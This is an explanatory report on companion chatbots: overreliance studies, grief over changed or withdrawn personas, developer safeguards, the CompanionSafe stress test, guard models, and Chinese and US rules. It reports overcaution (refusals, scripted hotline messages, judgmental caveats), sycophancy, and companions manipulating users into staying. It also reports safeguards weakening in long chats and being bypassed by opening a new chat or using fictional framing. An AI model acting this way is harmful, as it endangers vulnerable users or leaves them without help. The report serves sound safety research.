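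### When reliance becomes overreliance

A driver who follows a wrong direction from a navigation app has relied on it too much. Emotional support has no such test, because nobody can say how much comfort from a chatbot is too much. *From Reliance to Overreliance* therefore looks at how someone relies on a companion chatbot rather than how often. Reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, it crowds out other people, or the user hands over important decisions to the chatbot.

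The researchers applied this definition to 114 transcripts from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing those that were only role-play. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Evidence of harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 10.5% of the transcripts, or about 12, so most conversations with signs of overreliance contained no visible harm. Harm that happens away from the chat, such as a neglected friendship, may not appear in a transcript, and people who donate their chats may be less troubled than those who refuse.

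Counting affectionate messages would therefore be a bad way to find people in trouble. In the harmful cases, signs of affection tended to appear alongside distress, deference to the chatbot and a lack of other support.

### Should companions exist?

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has argued that most people want more social connection than they have and that chatbots could help. De Freitas and colleagues add that companions are cheap and can reach people in remote areas or with limited mobility. However, the Canadian trial suggests that pairing lonely people with each other works better. But somebody has to organise the pairing, and the students in the trial already had many other people around them at their university. Dunn, the trial's senior author, says that companions could be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly, but no trial described here has tested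 that group separately.

The experiments by Shi and colleagues raise a harder problem for the argument from scarcity. Participants chose whether to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Someone who turns to a chatbot because no person is available has not chosen it over a person, and may get less from it than someone who prefers it. The chatbot may still be better than no conversation, but the experiments did not test that comparison.

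Critics worry mainly that companion chatbots will displace human relationships. Shi and colleagues found that even people who had wanted a human became more willing to choose AI after talking to it, and they argue that such choices gradually steer people away from human connection. Petrova (2026) describes research in which companions seemed to improve users' mental health but weaken their offline relationships.

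A defender can answer that 93% of the young people in Gallup's survey had at least one strong friendship in person, and that online friendships mostly added to those friendships instead of replacing them. The British trial also found no loss of social health from a friendly chatbot, but it compared friendly chatbots with cold ones, so it would not show a loss of time with other people if both kinds caused it equally. Fréget's experiment bears more directly on whether chatbots displace time with other people, and its results favour the critics.

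Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has defended treating "adult users like adults". On this view, adults may spend their evenings with a chatbot just as they may spend them playing video games, whether or not it improves their health. The average results partly support him, since four weeks of talking to a friendly AI did no measurable harm.

Kirk and colleagues' data also support the best reply, that using the product can change what people want. A month with a friendly chatbot increased the desire for AI companionship without improving wellbeing, so users want to continue partly because they have already used it. The same is true of many pleasures, and it hardly justifies a ban for adults. But it weakens a company's claim that heavy use proves satisfaction, particularly if its characters beg users not to leave. Kirk and colleagues see more promise in letting users choose a chatbot's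 manner, provided they know the choice can affect more than style.

The case for a ban is strongest for minors. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that assesses media for families, recommended in 2025 that nobody under 18 use AI companions. It cited exposure to sexual and dangerous content, as well as concerns about development, because adolescents are still learning how relationships work. Character.AI also decided to bar minors from open-ended chat.

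One objection to a ban for minors is that some teenagers have nobody else to talk to. In the 2025 survey of American teenagers, 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support, according to the 2026 review. Teenagers whom a companion app turns away may also switch to a general assistant, which can become just as intimate. Supporters of a ban can reply that a teenager without a trusted adult needs one, and that a product designed to hold attention is a poor substitute. Neither side has trials in minors to rely on, since the month-long British trial and the Replika trial included only adults. The case for a ban therefore rests on precaution, case reports and what is known about adolescents in general.

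De Freitas takes a position between banning companion chatbots and allowing unrestricted access. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, he thinks loneliness is most common among the elderly and the young, particularly young men, and that chatbots for these groups would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

### When a persona changes or disappears

Losing a companion can also hurt users. When Replika restricted erotic role-play in early 2023, the app, name and avatar stayed the same, but many users felt that someone else was now answering. In a 2024 working paper on the change, De Freitas and other researchers found that users saw a break in their companion's identity, and that those who did were more likely to mourn the companion and to think less of the "new" version.

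Users recognise a companion by how it jokes, comforts and flirts. If a persona consists of these habits, a user may regard a change to them as a death, even when the developer regards it as routine maintenance.

Users reacted similarly when a smaller app, Soulmate, closed. *From Reliance to Overreliance* cites research in which Soulmate users described the shutdown as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. These accounts show that the distress can be serious, but they don't measure how common it is.

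General assistants can cause the same kind of loss. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored it for paying users after an outcry from people who missed its warmth. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT permanently in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share is still a few hundred thousand people, though some of them valued the model only for its writing style and not as a companion.

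GPT-4o also shows why a developer can't simply promise to keep every persona. The warmth that some users mourned came with the sycophancy seen in many of the delusional spirals, so keeping the model would have protected some users while putting others at risk.

Developers can control how a persona ends. In the British trial, among participants who chose to say goodbye, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% of those with the other versions. Because participants chose whether to say goodbye, the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that a companion should not turn cold just before it disappears. Replika's change came close to this when previously affectionate characters began to refuse advances without warning.

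Advance notice would give users time to save conversations, say goodbye and tell someone about the loss. A gradual change in the chatbot's manner might be easier for users than a sudden one, but no trial has compared the two, and concealing the change would be dishonest. From the start, companies could also avoid selling a companion as a partner for life while reserving the right to replace the model next month, which encourages an attachment they have no plan to sustain.

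## Safety training, filters and tests for emotional content

By the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it had retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond differently to users in distress, and other developers had also made changes. Developers usually combine several safeguards because each one misses some cases. They write a standard for good replies, train the model on it, scan conversations for danger, send some messages to another model, direct users to human help and restrict what minors can do.

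### Writing a standard with clinicians

A developer has to decide what a good reply to a suicidal or delusional user looks like before it can train a model to write one. OpenAI does this with guides that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and the replies it does and doesn't want. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the update OpenAI released on 3 October 2025. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated replies from different models or advised on the general approach.

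In one of OpenAI's published examples of how to meet the standard, a user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, and offers a short calming exercise. It then suggests talking to a professional, a friend or the 988 crisis line, and asks which part feels most frightening. The reply neither confirms the belief nor disputes what the user saw in the sky. But with several lists, it is rather long for someone who has just begged for help.

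Clinicians often disagree about such replies. When OpenAI asked them whether a reply was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. How much better than chance this is depends on how many replies they rejected. If two clinicians each rejected half of the replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time, so 74% agreement would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each rejected a fifth at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be only a small improvement. Because clinicians disagree, a high score against the written standard means that a model follows OpenAI's rules, which some clinicians would have written differently.

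### What the training achieved

To evaluate the October update, OpenAI used an automated grader to score replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind, had clinicians compare the new model's replies with GPT-4o's, and estimated the change in everyday use.

| Kind of conversation | Replies meeting the standard, August GPT-5 | Replies meeting the standard, October GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in substandard replies in everyday use |
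|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 42% | 80% |

The automated grader recorded a much larger improvement than the clinicians did. In its results, substandard replies about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, whereas the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. The clinicians compared the new model with an older model than the grader's baseline, which should have made the improvement look larger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that the August GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The test conversations may have differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the grader applies the same guides that OpenAI uses in training,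 so the model may have learned to follow the guides better than it learned to write replies a psychiatrist would approve of.

The training had a smaller effect on replies to hostile content. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies on threatening harassment rose only from 65% to 71%. On a test of factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44%, and invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. These two changes are small and may have other causes, but they are consistent with training for warmth somewhat reducing accuracy.

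A new model can also lose some of the earlier gains. In November 2025, OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.1 Instant on the same kinds of test. Compared with the October update, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. Both rates were still far lower than in August.

Anthropic also found some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026, discussed suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Anthropic reports mixed results for the later Mythos 5.1, which gave somewhat more undesirable replies to single harmful requests than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt again helped. Such instructions protect people who use Anthropic's own app, but a company that builds a companion on the same model writes its own system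 prompt and may leave them out.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's autumn 2026 model, matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every test of difficult conversations drawn from real use. OpenAI ran these tests without the surrounding filters, so the improvement is in the model itself. OpenAI warns that the conversations are deliberately hard and that the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

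### Detecting danger and switching models

Training lowers the chance of a bad reply but doesn't eliminate it, so developers also run classifiers, small models that scan conversations for particular content. In August 2025 OpenAI said ChatGPT blocks replies that its classifiers flag as breaking the safety rules, with stricter settings for minors and for people who haven't logged in. OpenAI admitted some content had got through, usually because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

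A classifier can also pass a message to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced this kind of routing in September. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system chooses a model for each message and that any switch is temporary. A user who is talking to GPT-4o about a bereavement might get the next reply from GPT-5 and the one after that from GPT-4o again. ChatGPT identifies the active model only if the user asks. Turley was responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, who were understandably upset, since the model changed when they were confiding something painful.

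Routing helps only if the second model is better at handling distress. OpenAI originally planned to route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. In scores it published that November, its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking gave acceptable replies on mental health 47% of the time, compared with 25% for the August default model. The reasoning model was therefore an improvement in September, but the October update, an ordinary model with the right training, scored 94%.

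The mildest intervention is to suggest a break, as ChatGPT does during very long sessions. The suggestion might help someone who has lost track of the time, but it is easy to dismiss.

### Offering human help

ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory elsewhere. On claude.ai, Anthropic uses a classifier to flag suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it flags either, a banner offers a call or chat with a trained person. The banner uses a network of helplines in more than 170 countries that the company ThroughLine maintains. Anthropic also offers a free safety plan alongside the helpline directory.

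If the helpline is in a banner rather than in the reply, the user sees the number at once, and Claude can keep responding to what they wrote instead of stopping to give contact details.

Some safeguards involve company staff. In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that the team may contact the police if the threat is imminent. At that time, OpenAI did not report users who might harm themselves, to protect their privacy. It was considering ways to let users contact a chosen friend or relative with one click, or to have ChatGPT do so in severe cases. Anthropic has procedures for concerns that come from users or third parties rather than from its classifiers.

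### Limits for minors

Developers either change how the chatbot behaves with minors or keep minors out. OpenAI takes the first approach with users it knows or predicts to be under 18. It trains GPT-6 Astra not to take part in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. It also sets stricter limits on sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous challenges, and gives parents some controls. In OpenAI's tests, Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for teenagers, including emotional reliance and self-harm. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and activities.

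Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, after capping it at two hours a day. Anthropic requires all users of claude.ai to be adults, but relies mostly on users to report their age truthfully. If a user mentions being a minor, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

Self-declared age is a weak barrier. Common Sense Media's *Claude* tested the chatbot using accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude asked testers their age before discussing some sensitive subjects but not others, with no clear pattern. It kept talking to them even after substantial evidence that they were teenagers, and any caution prompted by that evidence disappeared when they started a new chat. Age prediction would catch some of these users, but it would also mistake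 some adults for minors and restrict them.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, the model correctly gives a hotline to a user who mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages gives an answer that breaks the same safeguards.

OpenAI did not explain the mechanism, but how language models work suggests some causes. As in the delusional spirals, each earlier reply that went along with the user makes another such reply more likely. Warning signs also become harder to connect. A question that would be harmless from most people can be dangerous from someone who wrote about wanting to die 200 messages earlier, and a classifier that checks only the latest message will miss the danger. Finally, a model trained mainly on short conversations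 gets little training in resisting a user after hours of pressure.

Single-message tests can miss the weakness entirely. In 2025, Anthropic ran three kinds of test on its models without the claude.ai system prompt. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Test about suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
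| Conversation with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

A developer that used only the first test would have thought the three models were about equally safe. The third test is meant to be hard, because the model reads an older model's replies, some of them poor, as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The tests used different scenarios, so the differences between rows don't isolate the effect of length. Still, Opus 4.5 recovered from bad conversations far more often than Opus 4.1.

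In October 2025, OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 on new, difficult long conversations and estimated that the model was over 95% reliable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further training to connect warning signs across a conversation. Safe replies in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

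When a user starts a new chat, a chatbot may lose track of warning signs from an earlier one. Common Sense Media's testers showed signs of suicidal thinking in a chat with Claude, which refused their request for information about harmful substances and offered crisis resources. When they asked again in a new chat, Claude answered in detail, even though its memory feature carried other information between chats. Presenting a request as fiction also got around some refusals.

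OpenAI's remedy is the "safety summary", a short factual note about an earlier danger that a separate model writes for use in later chats. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries and related training improved safe replies across several conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. If a note wrongly said that a user was suicidal, the chatbot could be oddly guarded in later chats, and the user might never learn why. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

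Users of Claude can view, edit and delete the profile its memory keeps about them. Common Sense Media considers this good for privacy but bad for safety, because a teenager can delete the information that made Claude careful.

GPT-6 Astra improved again on conversations where the danger isn't apparent from any single message. Activation capping, which limits activations inside the model, might address the same weakness, but researchers have tested it only on open-weight models with simulated users.

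### CompanionSafe and users who apply pressure

Most of these results come from companies testing their own assistants. *CompanionSafe*, published in October 2026 by researchers in Shanghai and Xi'an, tests how ten models from several companies behave when they play companions.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5 break down the 13 kinds of harm that Zhang and colleagues had found in Replika conversations into 135 specific behaviours, such as dismissing the user's feelings as trivial. They then built 100 fictional users for each kind of harm from attributes such as age, mood, money worries and number of close friends. For each user, GPT-4o wrote a suitable companion and a scene that could bring out one of the behaviours, which produced 1,300 settings. For example, a user might turn to the companion after a quarrel and set a boundary that the companion could respect or ignore.

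In each conversation, Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to push the companion towards the harmful behaviour. The model under test received only its character description and the conversation, not a description of the behaviour being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the companion had shown the behaviour. The researchers compared its judgements with human labels on 390 conversations, and agreement was 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

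They ran all the settings separately at four lengths. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the companion behaved harmfully.

| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
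| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0 | 20.1 | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0 | 25.6 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 35.1 | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2 | 39.7 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 40.5 | 51.3 | 57.9 |

The average unsafe rate rose from 9.80% at one turn to 28.14% at seven. At seven turns, the worst model's unsafe rate was more than ten times the best model's, and there were good and bad models among both the open and the closed ones. A company that builds a companion app can therefore greatly reduce the risk by choosing a safer model.

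The rise would occur even if the risk per reply stayed constant, because a longer conversation contains more replies and a single harmful one makes the whole conversation count as unsafe. The researchers recorded when the first harmful reply came in the seven-turn conversations. Calculated from those records, the risk per reply among conversations that were still safe was about 4.6% for the first reply, 6% for the second and third, 5% for the fourth and fifth, and 3% for the last two. Part of the fall after the third reply must be due to weaker models failing early and dropping out of the count, so the risk could still have grown for some individual models. Seven turns is also short compared with the very long exchanges in which OpenAI saw its safeguards weaken.

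The rates also depend on which model plays the user. On a smaller set of conversations, the overall unsafe rate was 18.65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user and 5.13% with GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose Gemini because it provoked the most failures. That choice makes the test useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting rates greatly overstate how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

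### Harms specific to relationships

*CompanionSafe* finds that the safest models are still vulnerable to harms that arise from the relationship itself: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. Among the five models with the lowest unsafe rates, the average rate was 9.54% for these four harms and 6.37% for the other nine.

Almost all of this difference comes from infidelity, such as the companion declaring love for someone else. The five models averaged 18.6% on infidelity, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest overall, reached 27%. The other three relationship harms average about 6.5%, much the same as the rest of the harms. A companion's "affair" can hurt someone who is attached to it, as some Replika users reported, but most people would worry more about control and manipulation. For those harms, the results don't show that good general safety training fails to carry over to companions.

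### How well guard models catch these harms

Most guard models look for general dangers such as violence and hate speech. The researchers gave three of them the 13 categories and tested them on 857 excerpts from the simulated conversations, 528 of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard did not correctly identify any cases of disregard, control, manipulation or infidelity. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B recognised some cases of control and infidelity but none of disregard or manipulation.

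The researchers then trained their own guard model, CompanionGuard, by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 excerpts. They cut off each harmful conversation after the first bad reply and used the same conversation without that reply as a safe example. This trained the guard to flag the bad reply rather than the tense conversation around it. A version trained on whole conversations wrongly flagged 45.9% of safe excerpts, compared with 27.05% for the version trained on the shortened ones.

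| Guard or judge | Accuracy | F1 for detecting any harm | Average F1 across all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 73.5% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.4% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 59.6% | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.7% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The scores in the first two columns look better than they are because most of the excerpts were harmful. A program that flagged everything would have an accuracy of 61.6% and an F1 score of 0.76, which would beat both ready-made guards and almost match CompanionGuard. The last column is more informative because it measures how well each guard names the right kind of harm, and CompanionGuard is clearly ahead on that measure.

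CompanionGuard caught about 74% of harmful excerpts, calculated from its overall figures. It did well on control and infidelity, with F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.76, but reached only 0.46 on manipulation and 0.24 on disregard. Disregard, like coldness, is hard to detect because the harm often lies in what the companion failed to say. CompanionGuard learned from labels that Claude Sonnet 5 produced, so it may miss the same harms that model misses.

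CompanionGuard's F1 score for detecting harm fell to 0.59 on the real Replika conversations that Ren and colleagues collected for *AICompanionBench*. Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.30 on the same conversations.

General language models can do better on that collection. Ren and colleagues found that the models categorized between 26% (Llama 3 8B) and about 85% (GPT-4o) of conversations correctly. Larger models generally did better, but step-by-step reasoning didn't consistently help. Self-harm was nearly as difficult as manipulation, with 17 of the 20 models below 80% precision.

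A model can raise few false alarms and still classify conversations poorly. The small Qwen3 model wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless conversations, but it put just 53% of all conversations in the right category. Among the more accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 9% of harmless conversations and GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26%. These rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because Ren and colleagues kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged, so the harmless ones were those most likely to be wrongly flagged.

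### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves an acute crisis, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The chance that an alert is real is:

P(crisis given an alert) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the share of conversations that involve a crisis, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 100 in a million conversations involve a crisis, and the classifier catches 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, it produces 9,999 false alerts. Fewer than one alert in 100 is then real, even though the classifier labels about 99% of all conversations correctly.

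Even if the classifier's rate of wrong flags fell to 0.1%, only 9% of its alerts would be correct. For half to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one conversation in 10,500. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases.

A second model can filter out many of the false alerts. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 86 real alerts and 500 false ones would remain, so roughly one in seven would be real. But the two models together would miss 14 of the 100 crises instead of five. The second model would also remove fewer false alerts if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

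The right response to an alert depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Showing a helpline banner to 9,999 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes would do a lot. It therefore makes sense that OpenAI has people review threats against others before it contacts the authorities.

A guard model that checks every reply has a similar problem. If 1% of a companion app's replies were harmful and CompanionGuard performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 275,000 of every million replies, and only 7,400 of those would be harmful. An app that rewrote every flagged reply would alter more than a quarter of its harmless replies. To alter fewer, the developer would have to raise the threshold for flagging, and the guard would then miss more harmful replies.

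### Overcorrection

Safeguards can also harm the people they are meant to protect. A person who mentions a past suicide attempt while discussing their recovery may get an abrupt refusal, a scripted hotline message or a lecture, and may decide not to mention it again.

Outright refusals now seem to be rare, at least in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research, or about one in 1,300. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, it reports one of the lowest refusal rates of any recent model. But refusal rates measure only whether a model answered, so a model can score well while giving patronising answers or repeating the same helpline number in every message.

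Developers have also begun to look at tone. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats", and Anthropic's longer tests check whether Claude offers resources without being overbearing. Tone is harder to score than refusals, and the clinicians disagreed about OpenAI's replies, which suggests that no single score would satisfy everyone.

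Experts disagree about which behaviour is the mistake. Common Sense Media praised Claude for telling a tester, who was posing as someone with symptoms of psychosis and refusing help, that it would not keep engaging. The organisation wanted a quick handover to people who could help, and criticised Claude for asking too many follow-up questions in sensitive conversations. Yet in the four-week experiment with GPT-4.1, the fall in follow-up questions to distressed users looked like growing coldness. Firmly ending a conversation may prompt one person to call a doctor and leave another alone at night. Testers playing a part can't show which outcome is more common, because they aren't ill and the conversation has no consequences for them.

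Efforts to avoid refusing can lead chatbots to give too much information. Common Sense Media describes a habit of warning against something dangerous and then explaining how to do it. Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than it should have when trying to reduce the harm from a risky activity.

Anthropic's tests of sycophancy show how hard it is to make a model push back enough but not too much. When its models took over older conversations in which Claude might have been too agreeable, Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but testers sometimes found the pushback excessive, so Anthropic reduced it in Opus. Users have little reason to complain about agreement, so a developer that relies on complaints will tend to end up with the more agreeable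 model.

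## Laws and lawsuits

Most of the safeguards described so far began as companies' own choices. China now has national rules for chatbots that form emotional bonds with users, and several US states have narrower laws. Bereaved families and state governments are also asking courts to apply older laws on defective products and misleading claims.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, factual question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces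 Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures don't mention foreign providers and probably don't apply to them.

As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, Article 8 prohibits content including "verbal violence" that harms users' dignity and mental health, and anything that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. It also bars providers from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.

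Article 8 also prohibits "excessively catering to users", which is close to a legal ban on sycophancy. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes the ban as covering catering that either causes dependence or damages real relationships. Under the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the catering must do both, so a regulator would need evidence of a damaged relationship, which chat logs rarely contain.

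Other articles deal with particular situations:

- When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and not prolong the conversation (Article 19). This would rule out many of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found.
- Users must know that they are talking to AI. They get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a prominent warning if they show signs of overdependence (Article 18).
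- If a user clearly expresses suicidal intent, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13).
- Providers must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer other covered services to children under 14 (Article 14).

Providers that refuse to correct a violation, or commit a serious one, face suspension and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health, which is still small enough that suspension is the only serious threat to a large company.

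The measures would probably not have covered the insults Yuanbao sent in January 2026 to a user who wanted help with code, because a request to fix an emoji feature is not sustained emotional interaction. China's broader rules on generative AI still apply to services like Yuanbao.

### Changes from the draft

The regulator had published a draft on 27 December 2025, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates it in full. The final version is narrower but stricter about minors.

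| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction |
| Excessive catering to users | Not mentioned | Prohibited if it has the harmful effects described above |
| Explicit talk of suicide | A human operator takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes, with no required human takeover |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Virtual partners and relatives banned |
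| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Heaviest penalty | Suspension | Suspension and a fine |

Having a person take over a chatbot conversation would have been difficult to organise and might have backfired. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) cites the scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger suddenly entering a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Singer and Sheehan had also expected the regulator to soften the rule on training data, because almost all Chinese AI companies train on users' conversations.

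The clause on manipulation also became narrower. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation that harmed a user's dignity and mental health, but the final clause covers manipulation that leads to a bad decision. A message that makes someone miserable without changing what they do fits the draft's wording better.

### The first weeks of enforcement

The largest platforms acted before anyone penalised them. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its user-made characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen did the same on 15 July. Just Security puts Doubao's monthly users at about 345 million in March and Qwen's at 166 million, though only some of these users had such characters. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily (2026), in *拟人化互动服务之变*, that the platforms could not check whether each character had become a companion,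 so closing them all was the safe choice.

Doubao gave users less than two weeks' notice of the closure. Some people lost characters modelled on dead relatives, and others lost characters they had regarded as partners for two years. Article 20 requires advance notice of a closure where possible but sets no minimum period, so the rules, though meant to prevent emotional harm, did little to reduce the harm that complying with them caused users.

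Many users moved to smaller companion apps. Beijing Daily reporters tested several of these in the first days (*“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地*, 2026). On many characters, the notice that the user was talking to AI was in small grey text, barely visible against the background. On Xingye, the Chinese sister app of Talkie, a message after about ten exchanges announced a new document that might be about the user and cost about 4 yuan to unlock. This resembles the promise of "one more thing" that kept people chatting in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, except that here the user pays. Xingye's phone number for complaints about harmful content was out of service when the reporters called.

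The enforcement that Chinese newspapers described in July and August consisted of removals and corrections, some of them made before the measures took effect. In May, local regulators had the app EchoMe withdrawn for changes, and by July a campaign in Shanghai had removed 14,000 user-made characters. On 20 July the national regulator announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Peng (2026) reports in *AI伴侣乱象调查续* that it will cover AI characters that produce suggestive content.

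Age checks remain easy to avoid. Beijing News' *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) describes a girl in her last year of junior high school who had four accounts on one companion app in August. Three were adult accounts, which mostly offered her romantic plots and had no time limit.

### US state laws, duty by duty

*Chatbot laws*, by Eichen and Leong, lists eleven US states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve but names the same eleven. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill, and another in Hawaii was awaiting the governor's signature. The table compares four of the laws.

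| Law | Reminders that the chatbot is AI | Limits for minors | Who can sue | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S3008C | At least every three hours | No separate limits | The state | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | When a reasonable person might be misled, and every three hours for known minors | Safeguards against sexually explicit material | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |
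| Oregon, SB 1546 | Disclosure required | No simulated romance or emotional dependence | Injured users, for $1,000 per violation | January 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Hourly for minors | No manipulative tactics to keep them engaged | Injured users, under consumer protection law | January 2027 |

Only the New York and California laws in the table apply in December 2026. Nebraska's takes effect in July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

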